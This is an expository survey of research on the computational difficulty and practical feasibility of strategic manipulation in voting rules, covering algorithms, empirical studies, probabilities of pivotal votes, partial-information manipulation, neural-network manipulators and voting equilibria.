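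The search stays manageable because saving a candidate commits the manipulator's ballot to that candidate for at least one round. Let T(k) be the largest number of steps needed when k candidates remain and the ballot is uncommitted. Letting candidate x be eliminated leaves k−1 candidates and an uncommitted ballot. Saving x also leaves k−1 candidates, but the manipulator has no further choice until x is eliminated, when at most k−2 remain. Therefore T(k) ≤ 2 + T(k−1) + T(k−2), which grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.62 for each extra candidate. With m candidates and n voters, the running time is at most proportional to (m+n) × 1.62^m. The exponential factor is about 123 for ten candidates and about 15,000 for twenty, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings of twenty candidates.

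Conitzer and colleagues also constructed elections that reach this bound, in which the manipulator can postpone every elimination by one round. They expected the algorithm to finish much faster on most elections, because one vote among many would rarely save any candidate more than once.

### Walsh's experiments

Walsh tested this expectation in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010). He first sped up the algorithm by making it abandon a branch once the manipulator's candidate is eliminated and stop at the first successful manipulation. He then compared the original and faster versions on elections with as many voters as candidates, in which every ranking was equally likely. The table gives average running times on a Pentium 4 desktop computer.

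| Voters and candidates | Original algorithm | Walsh's version |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of each | 0.63 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 64 of each | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 128 of each | 1 hour 49 minutes | 3 minutes |

In his main experiments, Walsh varied the numbers of voters and candidates from 1 to 128 and generated 1,000 elections for each setting. With the number of voters fixed, the number of search steps grew by a factor of about 1.008 per extra candidate, compared with 1.62 in the worst case. It grew faster when voters and candidates increased together, from about 960 steps with 64 of each to 159,000 with 128 of each, or a factor of roughly 1.08 per extra candidate.

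Real voters often agree, so Walsh also generated correlated votes. He drew rankings from an urn and returned each with extra copies, so that the second voter had an even chance of copying the first. The search then grew by a factor of only 1.001 per candidate. He found similar results with single-peaked votes and with two sets of real rankings. In one, ten teams of scientists had ranked 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft. The other came from a university hiring committee. To create larger elections from these rankings, however, he reused the same few ballots and duplicated candidates, so these tests are weaker evidence about large real elections than about small ones.

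Across millions of elections, the program almost always quickly found a manipulation or proved that none existed. The slow cases had many voters and many candidates, and a single vote could seldom change the result of such elections anyway. The number of other voters protected these elections, and the difficulty of the computation added very little. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that a single voter can easily work out whether and how to manipulate any instant-runoff election with at most a hundred voters and a hundred candidates. This is compatible with NP-hardness, which concerns how the difficulty grows as the size of the election increases without limit.

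Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, had already studied the veto rule with three candidates and weighted votes. The manipulators have to divide their weights between two rivals, so he could use a standard program for splitting lists of numbers. He generated 10,000 elections for each setting, with each ordinary voter vetoing a candidate at random. The program solved them with very little search, and raising the maximum weight from 256 to 65,536 made no noticeable difference.

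Walsh explained this with a rough calculation. The manipulators need to divide their vetoes carefully only if both rivals have fewer vetoes than the manipulators' candidate and the manipulators' combined weight barely covers the gap. He estimated that with k manipulators and random votes, the chance of such a close case shrinks slightly faster than 1/2^k. Trying every division takes about 2^k steps, so the hard cases are too rare to raise the average time much.

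He did manage to construct hard elections. Every ordinary voter vetoed the manipulators' candidate, and the manipulators had exactly twice the ordinary voters' total weight, so they could succeed only by splitting their veto weight evenly between the two other candidates. These elections are almost identical to those in the proof that manipulating veto is NP-hard. The search became slow when the weights had about as many binary digits as there were manipulators, but adding one random voter with a weight similar to a manipulator's made the problem easy again.

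### Fast methods for coalitions

A coalition whose members may cast different ballots has far more combinations to consider, so researchers turned to fast methods that can fail. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a greedy method for rules that give points for ballot positions. The coalition plans one ballot at a time, putting its candidate first and ranking the others from the lowest current score to the highest, so the strongest rival comes last.

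Conitzer and Walsh report that Michael Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that under Borda this method needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. The error in the earlier four-candidate example, where planning one ballot at a time took three manipulators instead of two, is therefore the largest possible. Any manipulation the method finds will work, and it can miss one only when the coalition has exactly the minimum number of members. For other rules that give points for positions, a related algorithm may need up to m−2 extra manipulators.

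Davies and colleagues proved that manipulating Borda is NP-hard for a coalition of two. They also adapted methods for packing boxes and scheduling machines to search for manipulations. In almost all the random elections they tested, these methods found the smallest coalition that could succeed.

A coalition can also hand the problem to a general-purpose solver for integer programs, which are lists of linear conditions on whole-number unknowns. Under Borda with k manipulators, let x(j,p) be the number of them who rank candidate j in place p. There are three sets of conditions:

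- each candidate appears k times in total, once on each ballot;
- each place is filled k times;
- no rival receives more points than it can without overtaking the coalition's candidate, whom all k members rank first.

Any table of numbers that meets the first two conditions can be split into k complete ballots, so the solver needs only m² unknowns, or 400 for twenty candidates, instead of one for each possible ranking. It may still take exponential time in the worst case.

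These methods rely on the way Borda adds up points, but in 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm described a method that works for many voting rules. The coalition first chooses any ballots for its members and computes the winner, w. For each other candidate, it then simulates an election in which all its members rank that candidate first and w last. Suppose the coalition can elect exactly two candidates, w and v. Suppose also that the rule is weakly monotone, which here means that if the coalition can elect v at all, w does not win when every member ranks v first and w last. Then v must win that simulation, so the method finds both possible winners after at most m counts, where m is the number of candidates.

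Conitzer and Sandholm concluded that no efficiently computable rule can usually satisfy these two conditions and also usually be hard to manipulate. Their simulations suggested that a coalition that can change the winner can usually choose between exactly two winners, but Faliszewski and Procaccia note that the simulations covered only particular vote distributions and few candidates. Instant runoff can also violate weak monotonicity. In the example above, the manipulator can elect a, yet c wins if the manipulator ranks a first and c last. The method still finds that a can win, but only because it also tries a vote with b first.

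### How large a coalition needs to be

One can often guess from a coalition's size alone whether it will succeed. If 10,000 voters choose between two candidates by tossing coins, the winning margin is typically around 100 votes, the square root of the number of voters. A coalition much smaller than this can rarely change the result, and a much larger one nearly always can.

Procaccia and Rosenschein proved a version of this for rules that give points for positions. Lirong Xia and Conitzer extended it to a much larger class that includes instant runoff, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs. They assumed that voters choose their rankings independently from the same distribution, in which every ranking has some chance. If the coalition grows more slowly than n^p for some p below 1/2, where n is the number of voters, its chance of changing the result tends to zero. Suppose instead that all rankings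 are equally likely and the coalition grows like n^p for some p above 1/2, but more slowly than n. A simple greedy procedure can then elect any candidate with probability 1 − O(e^(−Θ(n^(2p−1)))).

This left open what happens at the threshold itself. In Walsh's experiments with the veto rule, k manipulators facing n other voters could elect their candidate with a probability close to 1 − (2/3)e^(−k/√n). That probability rises from one in three with no manipulators, when the candidate may still win, to about 75% when k equals √n. Under instant runoff, a coalition of about √n voters, all required to cast the same ballot, had roughly an even chance of electing a randomly chosen candidate. The slowest searches involved smaller coalitions, which had little chance of success.

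Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that this gradual change occurs under all the rules in Xia and Conitzer's class. As c grows, the probability that a coalition of c√n members succeeds rises smoothly from zero to one. They took this as a sign that manipulation is easy in practice, because smooth transitions often accompany easy problems, while in many difficult problems the hardest cases lie where the chance of a solution jumps abruptly. This pattern comes from other problems, so it does not prove that manipulation is easy at the threshold.

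Their explicit guarantee is also very loose. For three candidates with equal chances, their formula says a coalition needs about 386√n voters to be 90% sure of being able to elect any candidate it chooses. That is more than the whole electorate when there are fewer than about 150,000 voters. Walsh's experiments give a better idea of how large a coalition actually needs to be.

The threshold applies only to open races, because Mossel and colleagues assume that every candidate keeps at least some fixed chance of winning however many people vote. If instead each of a million voters independently has a 52% chance of preferring a to b, the expected lead is 40,000 votes, forty times the square root of the number of voters. The coalition needed to overturn such a lead grows in proportion to the electorate.

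### Manipulation by random changes

Another group of results concerns how often a voter would succeed by changing its ballot at random. They are quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which guarantees only that at least one manipulable profile exists. They assume that all profiles are equally likely, and they measure a rule's distance from the theorem's exceptions, such as dictatorship, as the share of profiles, ε, whose winner would have to change for the rule to become one of those exceptions.

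*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proved the first such bound. A voter with three candidates can try all six ballots, so this result has no bearing on computational hardness. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended the bound to four or more candidates under neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed the neutrality condition. In the table, C and C′ are positive constants. For three candidates, the random change replaces the voter's whole ballot, and in the last two rows it reshuffles four neighbouring candidates on that ballot.

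| Result | Candidates | Rules covered | A random change by a random voter succeeds with probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | all | Cε^6 / n |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | neutral | C′ε^2 / n |
| Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel | 4 or more | neutral | ε^2 / (10^9 n^4 m^34) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | all | ε^15 / (10^41 n^68 m^167) |

Mossel and Rácz also showed that a random profile is manipulable with a probability of at least ε^15 / (10^39 n^67 m^166). Because these bounds are polynomial, the chance of success cannot shrink exponentially as the election grows under any rule that is far from the exceptions. But the bounds are too small to be useful to a manipulator. With ten voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1, their bound, the last in the table, is below 10^−220. Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimize it and do not believe that it is tight.

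However, a single voter's opportunities to manipulate become rarer in large elections. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality, a voter can manipulate at most a share of profiles proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters.

### What defenders can still argue

Friedgut and colleagues argued that such results do not make computational protection hopeless, and gave three reasons. Real votes are far from uniformly random. A small average chance of success is also compatible with a few voters finding manipulations easily while most find none. Finally, their bound for four or more candidates covered only neutral rules, but Mossel and Rácz have since extended the bound to non-neutral rules. Faliszewski and Procaccia also considered the question of computational protection open in 2010, because political electorates and groups of software agents both tend to have structured preferences.

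Procaccia and Rosenschein tried to avoid depending on one distribution by defining "junta" distributions, which concentrate on hard elections. They hoped that an algorithm that usually succeeds on these would usually succeed on others too. *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* objects that the three basic conditions for a junta distribution seem too weak to support this. It also points out that Procaccia and Rosenschein measured how often a fast algorithm gives the right answer, not the average time an always-correct algorithm needs.

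Mossel and colleagues accept that assuming independent votes is restrictive, but they argue that results based on this assumption still shift the burden of proof. If manipulation is easy when votes are uniformly random, anyone who claims that a rule is hard on average must name a distribution that excludes such cases and explain why it is natural. Walsh's hung elections provide such a distribution, but it is hard to justify as natural. Structured preferences do not reliably make manipulation harder either, since Conitzer and Walsh report that single-peaked preferences often make it easier to compute.

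A more serious objection is that the algorithms take the other voters' ballots as input, and a real manipulator usually has only a forecast of them. But this protection comes from the secrecy of the ballots, so it would also apply to a rule that is easy to manipulate, such as Borda.

Conitzer and colleagues mention another possible defence, a rule whose winner is itself hard to compute. Officials would count only once, while a manipulator would need to simulate many counts. But a count slow enough to deter a manipulator would also delay the result and make it harder for the public to check.

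### What AI systems add

Most of these methods have been public for more than a decade, but using them required finding the right paper, turning it into a program and entering the ballots correctly. A language model that can write code removes much of this work, because the user only has to describe the election and the result they want. The instant-runoff algorithm fits on about a page. Random reshuffling is even simpler because it needs only a program that counts the votes, and it requires no understanding of why the rule is hard to manipulate.

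AI agents could also make coalitions easier to organize. Walsh limited his instant-runoff coalitions to identical ballots, partly to keep communication simple. But the two manipulators in the Borda example could succeed only by casting different ballots. People may confuse their instructions or change their minds, but a program can easily send each member's agent its own ballot.

These algorithms do not give a coalition more votes. Ten manipulators among a million independent voters are a hundredth of the threshold size of 1,000, so even a perfect solver would usually find that they cannot change the result.

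## What a manipulator needs to know about the other voters

The solvers described so far start from a list of the other voters' ballots. A manipulator with only a forecast must estimate how likely its own ballot is to change the winner, then choose a ballot that does well across all the results it considers possible.

### The chance of being pivotal

In the simplest case, an election between two candidates, nobody gains by voting insincerely, but the calculation shows how often a single ballot matters. Suppose n other people vote and n is even. A further voter is pivotal if the others split exactly in half. If each of the others tosses a fair coin, the chance of an even split is close to √(2/(πn)), which is 0.8% for n = 10,000.

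The chance of a tie falls quickly if the others lean one way. If each of the n others votes for candidate a with probability 1/2 + d, the coin-toss figure shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2nd²). Owen and Grofman derived this exponential dependence on d² in *To vote or not to vote*. With a million voters and a 51–49 split, the factor is e^(−200), and the chance of a tie is about 10^(−90).

| Other voters | Each tosses a fair coin | Each has exactly a 51% chance of choosing a | That chance is itself uncertain: 51%, with a standard deviation of 2 points |
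|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 0.11% | 0.17% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.080% | 10^(−90) | 0.0018% |

The figure of 10^(−90) is right only if the voter knows the split in advance to within a tiny fraction of a percentage point, and no forecast is that precise. Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, complained that researchers had made this mistake for more than twenty years, although Good and Mayer had published the correct method in 1975. The last column of the table uses the correct method. Let f be the forecast's probability density for a's share of the vote. In a large election, the chance of an exact tie is then about f(1/2)/n. For a million voters, this is one in 57,000.

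In *Casting the decisive vote*, Ord gives a lower bound on a voter's chance of being pivotal that depends only on the number of voters, n, and the underdog's chance of winning, p. He assumes that the probability density of the favourite's vote share has a single peak. If that peak is above 50%, the density rises as the share goes from 0% to 50%, so its value at 50% is at least its average over that range, which is 2p. The chance of a tie is therefore at least about 2p/n. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning among a million voters, a voter has at least a one in five million chance of being pivotal.

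The bound is weak when the result is not in doubt. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) expects 15 to 20 million Californians to vote in a presidential election but puts the chance of a tie there far below one in 20 million.

Election records support the corrected calculation. In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) counted about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century. None was tied, but about 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. If all margins in that range were equally likely, the chance of a tie would be about one in 80,000 per election. According to the paper, recounts hardly affect such estimates, even though no single vote is certain to decide a disputed election.

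A single vote changes the result of an American presidential election only if it decides the outcome in a state whose electoral votes decide the election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated this chance from polls taken the week before the 2008 election. It was one in 60 million for the average voter and about one in 10 million in the states where it was highest, such as New Mexico and Virginia.

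Unequal weights can leave a voter with no chance of changing the outcome. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx describe four voters with weights of 12, 9, 6 and 2. Any two of the three largest have a majority, so the voter with weight 2 is never pivotal. That voter can work this out without knowing anything about the others' preferences.

Someone who is going to vote anyway can still benefit from manipulation when one ballot is unlikely to change the result, because the low odds reduce the value of a sincere ballot too. Suppose a voter in a plurality election likes c best, b next and a least, and a forecast gives a and b about 40% each and c 20%. A tie between a and b is unlikely, but a tie for first place involving c is far less likely, so a vote for b is worth more than a vote for c. To work this out, the voter only needs to know which two candidates are in front.

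### Ballots that cannot backfire

Other rules require more than the names of the front-runners, and a ballot that helps in one possible election may do harm in another. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, studied a cautious manipulator who refuses to take that risk. They describe its knowledge as an information set, which contains every profile of the other voters that is consistent with what it knows. An insincere ballot is a dominating manipulation if it meets two conditions:

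- under every profile in the information set, it gives the manipulator a result at least as good as the sincere ballot does;
- under at least one of these profiles, it gives a better result.

If the manipulator knows all the other ballots, the information set contains a single profile, and finding a dominating manipulation is the standard manipulation problem. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia proved that many rules are immune to a manipulator that knows nothing about the other ballots, meaning that it has no dominating manipulation. These rules include Borda, Condorcet methods and, given enough voters, every rule that awards points for ballot positions.

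Any lie could change the winner to someone the manipulator likes less. Suppose the manipulator prefers x to y but ranks y above x. The other voters may have left x and y tied and far ahead of the other candidates, in which case the lie elects y when a sincere ballot would have elected x.

Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, corrected and tightened these results. For rules that award points, they lowered the number of voters that guarantees immunity, from 48 to 18 with ten candidates. They also found an exception among Condorcet methods with an even number of voters. Their artificial rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate whom voter 1 ranks last. With four voters and three candidates, voter 1 can safely swap its second and third choices, because the rule then elects its second choice whenever there is no Condorcet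 winner. The exception disappears if, whenever some candidates lose no head-to-head contest, the rule chooses among exactly those candidates by a fixed order, such as alphabetical order.

A manipulator may know only part of each ballot. It might know that another voter prefers a to b, but not where that voter ranks c. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia represented such knowledge as an incomplete ranking for each voter and asked how hard it is to find a dominating manipulation.

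| Rule | Other ballots fully known | Other ballots partly known |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | easy | easy |
| Borda, Copeland, maximin, voting trees | easy | NP-hard |
| Instant runoff, ranked pairs | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A voting tree is a knockout tournament of head-to-head majority votes. For Borda and maximin, the problem is NP-hard even if the manipulator is unsure about at most four pairs of candidates on each ballot.

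In the proof for Borda, the difficulty lies in working out whether the manipulator's second choice, c, could win. The manipulator's favourite is w, and it considers moving c down one place, which takes a point from c. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia constructed elections in which this changes the result only if c would otherwise have won, and w then wins instead. The insincere ballot therefore cannot harm the manipulator, but it can help only if c would win under some way of filling in the missing preferences. These can be filled in differently on every ballot, and finding a combination that lets c win is NP-hard.

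Conitzer, Walsh and Xia concluded that limiting what voters know is a promising way to prevent strategic voting. Their hardness results, like the earlier ones, concern only the worst case and elections with many candidates. The immunity results do not depend on computing power, but they protect only against a manipulator who never takes a risk. A manipulator who expects a lie to help nine times in ten and hurt once may well tell it.

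### What different polls reveal

Voters often learn about one another from opinion polls, and the organizers of a vote among software agents can decide what to publish. Reijngoud and Endriss asked when a poll gives a voter a dominating manipulation. They assumed that everyone answers the poll sincerely and that the voter expects the others to vote as they answered.

A more informative poll can never make a voting rule harder to manipulate. If the poll lets a voter work out who would win for each ballot it could cast, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies as though the voter had seen the whole profile. The candidates' first-place totals are enough for this under plurality, and the size of every head-to-head majority is enough under Copeland and maximin.

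| The poll publishes | A dominating manipulation is possible under | Immune |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (none of the rules named here) | plurality, veto, Borda, maximin |
| only the winner | plurality, Borda | veto |
| only who wins each head-to-head contest | maximin, with an even number of voters | plurality, with more than ten voters |
| first-place totals | plurality | |
| the size of every head-to-head majority | Copeland, maximin | |

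Most of these results require at least three candidates, and some of the immunity results require about twice as many voters as candidates.

Under plurality, a voter can manipulate safely knowing only who won a poll that included its own answer. Suppose the candidates are a, b and c, and a voter who likes c best and b least told the pollster so. If the poll names b as the winner, the voter knows that a sincere ballot leads to the worst possible result, so it loses nothing by switching to a. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia had stated that most rules are immune to manipulation when the manipulator knows only the current winner, but they meant the winner before the manipulator's own ballot is added. That gives the voter less information, because a sincere ballot might still bring c level or put it ahead, and switching to a would give up that chance.

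Under maximin, ties can let a voter who knows the head-to-head results manipulate the election. Suppose a voter and one other both rank the candidates b-a-c, and two others vote c-a-b. Every head-to-head contest is tied at two votes each, and the alphabetical tie-break elects a. If the first voter swaps a and c on its ballot, a loses to c, and the tie-break between b and c elects b, the voter's favourite. The voter knows this will work because the published results show all three contests as tied. Under plurality, the same results are of little use to a cautious voter because they do not identify the candidate with the most first places.

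### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

A manipulator who accepts some risk will look for the ballot that does best on average. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested whether neural networks could learn to find that ballot. They trained over 100,000 networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting rules, with six kinds of information about the other voters. The elections had between 5 and 21 voters and between 3 and 6 candidates.

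Four of the rules were plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Nanson's rule, which consists of repeated Borda counts. The other four were Condorcet methods that differ in what they do when no candidate beats all the others:

- Black's rule elects the Borda winner.
- Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. When every voter ranks all the candidates, this is the same as maximin.
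- Split Cycle looks for cycles, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. It disregards the narrowest victory in each cycle and elects the candidates who then have no defeats left.
- Stable Voting chooses among the Split Cycle winners when there are several.

Each network received the utility that one voter, the manipulator, attached to each candidate. It also received one of the following facts about the election, calculated from everyone's sincere preferences:

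- each candidate's number of first places;
- the order of the candidates by first places, without the numbers;
- the size of the majority in every head-to-head contest;
- the order of these majorities from smallest to largest, without the numbers;
- only which candidate wins each contest;
- the winner or winners if everyone votes sincerely.

The network gave each possible ballot a probability, and Holliday and colleagues took the most probable one as its vote. During training they marked the best ballots for each election and adjusted the network to put more probability on them. They drew the elections from three models of voters' preferences. In the first, utilities were random and independent. In the second, voters and candidates were points on a plane, and voters preferred closer candidates. In the third, a Mallows model, voters' rankings varied randomly around a common ranking.

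To measure success, Holliday and colleagues calculated the profitability of each ballot:

profitability = (expected utility from the chosen ballot − expected utility from the sincere ballot) / (utility of the best candidate − utility of the worst)

Suppose the manipulator's utilities are 10 for c, 6 for b and 0 for a, and a would win if it voted sincerely. A ballot that elects b has a profitability of 0.6. A ballot that only ties b with a has a profitability of 0.3, because a fair lottery breaks the tie. If b would have won under a sincere vote but the network's insincere ballot elects a, the profitability is −0.6. Holliday and colleagues averaged profitability over thousands of new elections for each network. They preferred this to counting how often a network voted insincerely, because many insincere ballots don't change the result. For comparison, they calculated the average for an ideal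 manipulator, who knows every ballot and always casts the best one in response.

Borda was highly manipulable even when a network knew only which candidate won each head-to-head contest. Learning to exploit Borda took smaller networks than learning to exploit Stable Voting. Black's rule shared the weakness, since it falls back on Borda. Plurality was also easy to manipulate, and knowing the order of the candidates by first-place votes was about as useful as knowing the exact totals.

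With six candidates, by contrast, first-place totals were almost useless against every rule except plurality. Head-to-head results were more useful. Under the random and Mallows models, large enough networks could use them to gain from manipulation under all eight rules, although the gains varied greatly. Also knowing the size of each majority helped little, except against Borda and Black's rule.

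Plurality was thus one of the rules that the networks exploited using head-to-head results, although Reijngoud and Endriss had proved that, with more than ten voters, it is immune to dominating manipulation based on the same information. The two findings are compatible because a head-to-head result makes some first-place totals more likely than others, and a network trained on thousands of elections can use these odds even if doing so sometimes gives it a worse result.

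The networks had little success manipulating instant runoff, even though an ideal manipulator gains more from it than from some of the other rules. This is probably because the result depends on the order of elimination, which none of the six kinds of information fully reveals. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules overall. When preferences came from points on a plane, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson.

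Minimax and Split Cycle resist manipulation because they leave less to gain even for someone who knows every ballot, while instant runoff resists it largely because manipulators know too little about the other ballots. Under the random and Mallows models, networks with head-to-head information came closer to the ideal manipulator's profit against Minimax and Split Cycle than against instant runoff. Ignorance protects instant runoff only partly, since a network that knew only the sincere winner still earned 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's profit. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, such a network earned almost nothing or made a loss.

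The networks also learned to manipulate Nanson profitably under the random and Mallows models, although manipulating Nanson is NP-hard. With six candidates there are only 720 ballots to try, so the difficulty comes from not knowing the other votes.

The ideal manipulator gained more from manipulation when there were more candidates, but the networks captured a smaller share of that gain with six candidates than with three. An even number of voters could also make a large difference. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because an even number of voters can produce tied contests that a single ballot can settle.

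The method cannot handle many more than six candidates, because the network needs a separate output for every possible ballot, and seven candidates would require 5,040. Holliday and colleagues planned to get past this limit with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They studied only one manipulator at a time and assumed that everyone else votes sincerely. They trained a separate network for each number of voters and candidates, and tested it on elections generated by the same model of preferences used to train it. A real committee's preferences may not resemble any of the three models, and a network could then misjudge the odds. The networks always received correct information, whereas a real manipulator has to obtain it.

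### Predicting the other votes with AI

Language models could supply some of this information by predicting how other people will vote. *Flock Vote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 2024 American presidential election, using an April 2024 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max model to simulate 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states. Each voter had a profile drawn from population statistics, including attributes such as age, race, occupation and religion. The model estimated how likely each voter was to vote for each candidate from this profile and a summary of the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion.

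The simulation predicted the right winner in six of the seven states. In the seventh, Nevada, it put Kamala Harris ahead by 0.17 percentage points, but Donald Trump won.

The vote shares were much less reliable than this suggests. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the background information for Pennsylvania in eight ways they considered neutral, the predicted Democratic share ranged from 36.2% to 58.6%. Listing the candidates in a different order reversed some simulated voters' preferences. Given the same neutral information about Georgia, the April version of Qwen-Max put the Republicans 10 points ahead, while a version released that September put the Democrats 16 points ahead. Zhou and colleagues called their choice of the April version fortuitous.

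These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. But estimates with errors this large are useless for judging whether a race is close, and a voter can already learn who the front-runners are from ordinary polls.

An excellent forecast of the other votes would help a voter recognize the elections in which its ballot matters, but it would not make those elections more frequent, since that depends on how the others vote. There are almost no such elections in an electorate of millions, so better prediction is much more useful in a small committee.

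Suppose a committee has eleven members, and one of them uses software to predict how each of the other ten will vote between two options. Each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. If the other ten voted by coin toss, the eleventh member would have a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote. If the software predicts a 5–5 split, that chance rises to 46%. It is about 10% if the software predicts 7–3, and only 0.15% if it predicts that all ten will agree. The member can therefore save its effort for votes that are likely to be close.

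Published voting records make predictions about other voters possible, and the idea is older than language models. Heard and Swartz estimated from judicial data how often a vote is decisive. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx cite that work and suggest doing the same for legislatures, using statistical estimates of each member's political position.

Voting records usually consist of choices between two options, where sincere voting is already the best strategy. To manipulate a vote among three or more candidates, a member needs to know how its colleagues rank them all. Past votes may show that a colleague prefers a to b without showing where c belongs, which leaves the manipulator with the incomplete rankings that Conitzer, Walsh and Xia studied. Software that reads colleagues' speeches and messages might fill some of the gaps. If it did, of the rules that Holliday and colleagues tested, instant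 runoff would probably lose the most protection against manipulation, because an ideal manipulator can gain much more under it than a poorly informed one.

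## Voting equilibria when every voter is strategic

The manipulators described so far faced voters who did not respond to them. If every voter votes strategically, each voter's best ballot depends on what the others will do. Game theorists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of ballots in which no voter can gain by changing only its own.

This condition rules out very little under plurality. Suppose three voters all vote for c, the candidate they like least. If one switches, c still wins two votes to one, so nobody gains by switching. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014) note in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* that with three or more voters, any candidate can win in some equilibrium, whatever the voters prefer. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) therefore calls the basic concept "effectively useless" for voting.

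One remedy is to assume that voters avoid any ballot that never gives them a better result than some alternative and sometimes gives them a worse one. This rules out voting for one's least-liked candidate under plurality. Duggan and Sekiya (2008) proved that plurality elections always have equilibria under this assumption, and gave an algorithm that finds one.

### Truth-biased and lazy voters

Another remedy is to give each voter a small bonus, either for voting for its favourite (a "truth-biased" voter) or for abstaining (a "lazy" voter). Elkind and colleagues make the bonus too small to outweigh any change in the result, so it matters only when the voter cannot change the result. Either bonus removes the equilibrium above, because each of the three voters would rather vote for its favourite or abstain. In all the versions Elkind and colleagues studied, a candidate whom every voter ranks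 last cannot win.

The two motives can lead to different winners. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, one voter ranks the candidates b-c-a, three rank them c-b-a, and ties go to the candidate earliest in the alphabet. Truth-biased voters all vote sincerely, and c wins by 3 to 1. With lazy voters, in the only equilibrium, the b supporter votes alone and b wins. If one c supporter also voted, b would win the tie. If two did, c would win, but the b supporter would then stop voting. One of the two c supporters would then stay home too, since one vote would be enough, and the b supporter could return and win the tie.

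The assumption that voters are lazy describes most elections poorly, because in any equilibrium where lazy voters give one candidate an outright lead, exactly one person votes. Truth bias gives more plausible results. Sincere voting is an equilibrium for truth-biased voters if it puts one candidate at least two votes ahead of every rival, and Elkind and colleagues expect such a lead in most large elections.

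Some bad equilibria remain even when voters are truth-biased. Suppose four voters rank the candidates a-b-c, four rank them b-c-a and one ranks them c-b-a, with ties broken alphabetically. If everyone votes sincerely, a and b tie and a wins. The five voters who like a least can prevent this by all voting for b or all voting for c. If the c supporter switches to b, b wins by 5 to 4. If the four b supporters switch to c instead, c wins by 5 to 4. Both outcomes are equilibria, because a would win if any voter who switched went back to their favourite. The equilibrium where c wins is bad because eight of the nine voters prefer b to c.

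### Coalitions and the Condorcet winner

A strong equilibrium also requires that no group of voters can all gain by changing their ballots together. In the nine-voter example, c's victory does not meet this requirement, because the four b supporters and one of the a supporters all prefer b to c, and b wins if these five vote for it. The equilibrium in which b wins is strong, because only four voters prefer a to b and only one prefers c to b.

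Under plurality with an odd number of voters, a strong equilibrium exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and that candidate wins. If a majority preferred another candidate to the winner, its members could all vote for that candidate and elect it. Conversely, if a Condorcet winner exists and everyone votes for it, any group that prefers some other candidate is a minority and cannot change the result.

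This result is attractive but assumes that any voters with a common interest can find one another and agree on a plan. In the example, the supporter of *a* would have to join four people who rank *a* last. Software agents that exchange messages could arrange this more easily than strangers at a polling station, although each would have to trust the others to vote as agreed.

### Equilibria based on beliefs about close races

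In practice, voters who cannot make agreements have to guess which candidates are in contention. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which voters choose ballots based on their preferences and their beliefs about which pairs of candidates might be close to a tie for first place, and the result justifies those beliefs. Such an equilibrium always exists.

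Let u_i be the voter's utility if candidate i wins, and p_ij the chance it gives to a near-tie between i and j. Under plurality, it votes for the candidate i with the highest value of

Σ p_ij (u_i − u_j), summed over all other candidates j.

*An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues, 1996) tested this theory by paying voters, in groups of 14, according to which candidate won.

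| Voters | Paid if Orange wins | Paid if Green wins | Paid if Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Orange supporters | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 Green supporters | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 Blue supporters | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue would lose a two-way race against either rival by 8 to 6. But suppose everyone expects that Orange and Green are equally likely to be in a close race with Blue, and that a near-tie between Orange and Green for first place is very unlikely. For an Orange supporter, the formula then values a vote for Orange at 0.5 × $1.30 = $0.65 and a vote for Green at 0.5 × $0.90 = $0.45. All voters therefore vote sincerely. Blue wins with 6 votes to 4 each for Orange and Green, and neither rival has emerged as the main challenger, as everyone expected.

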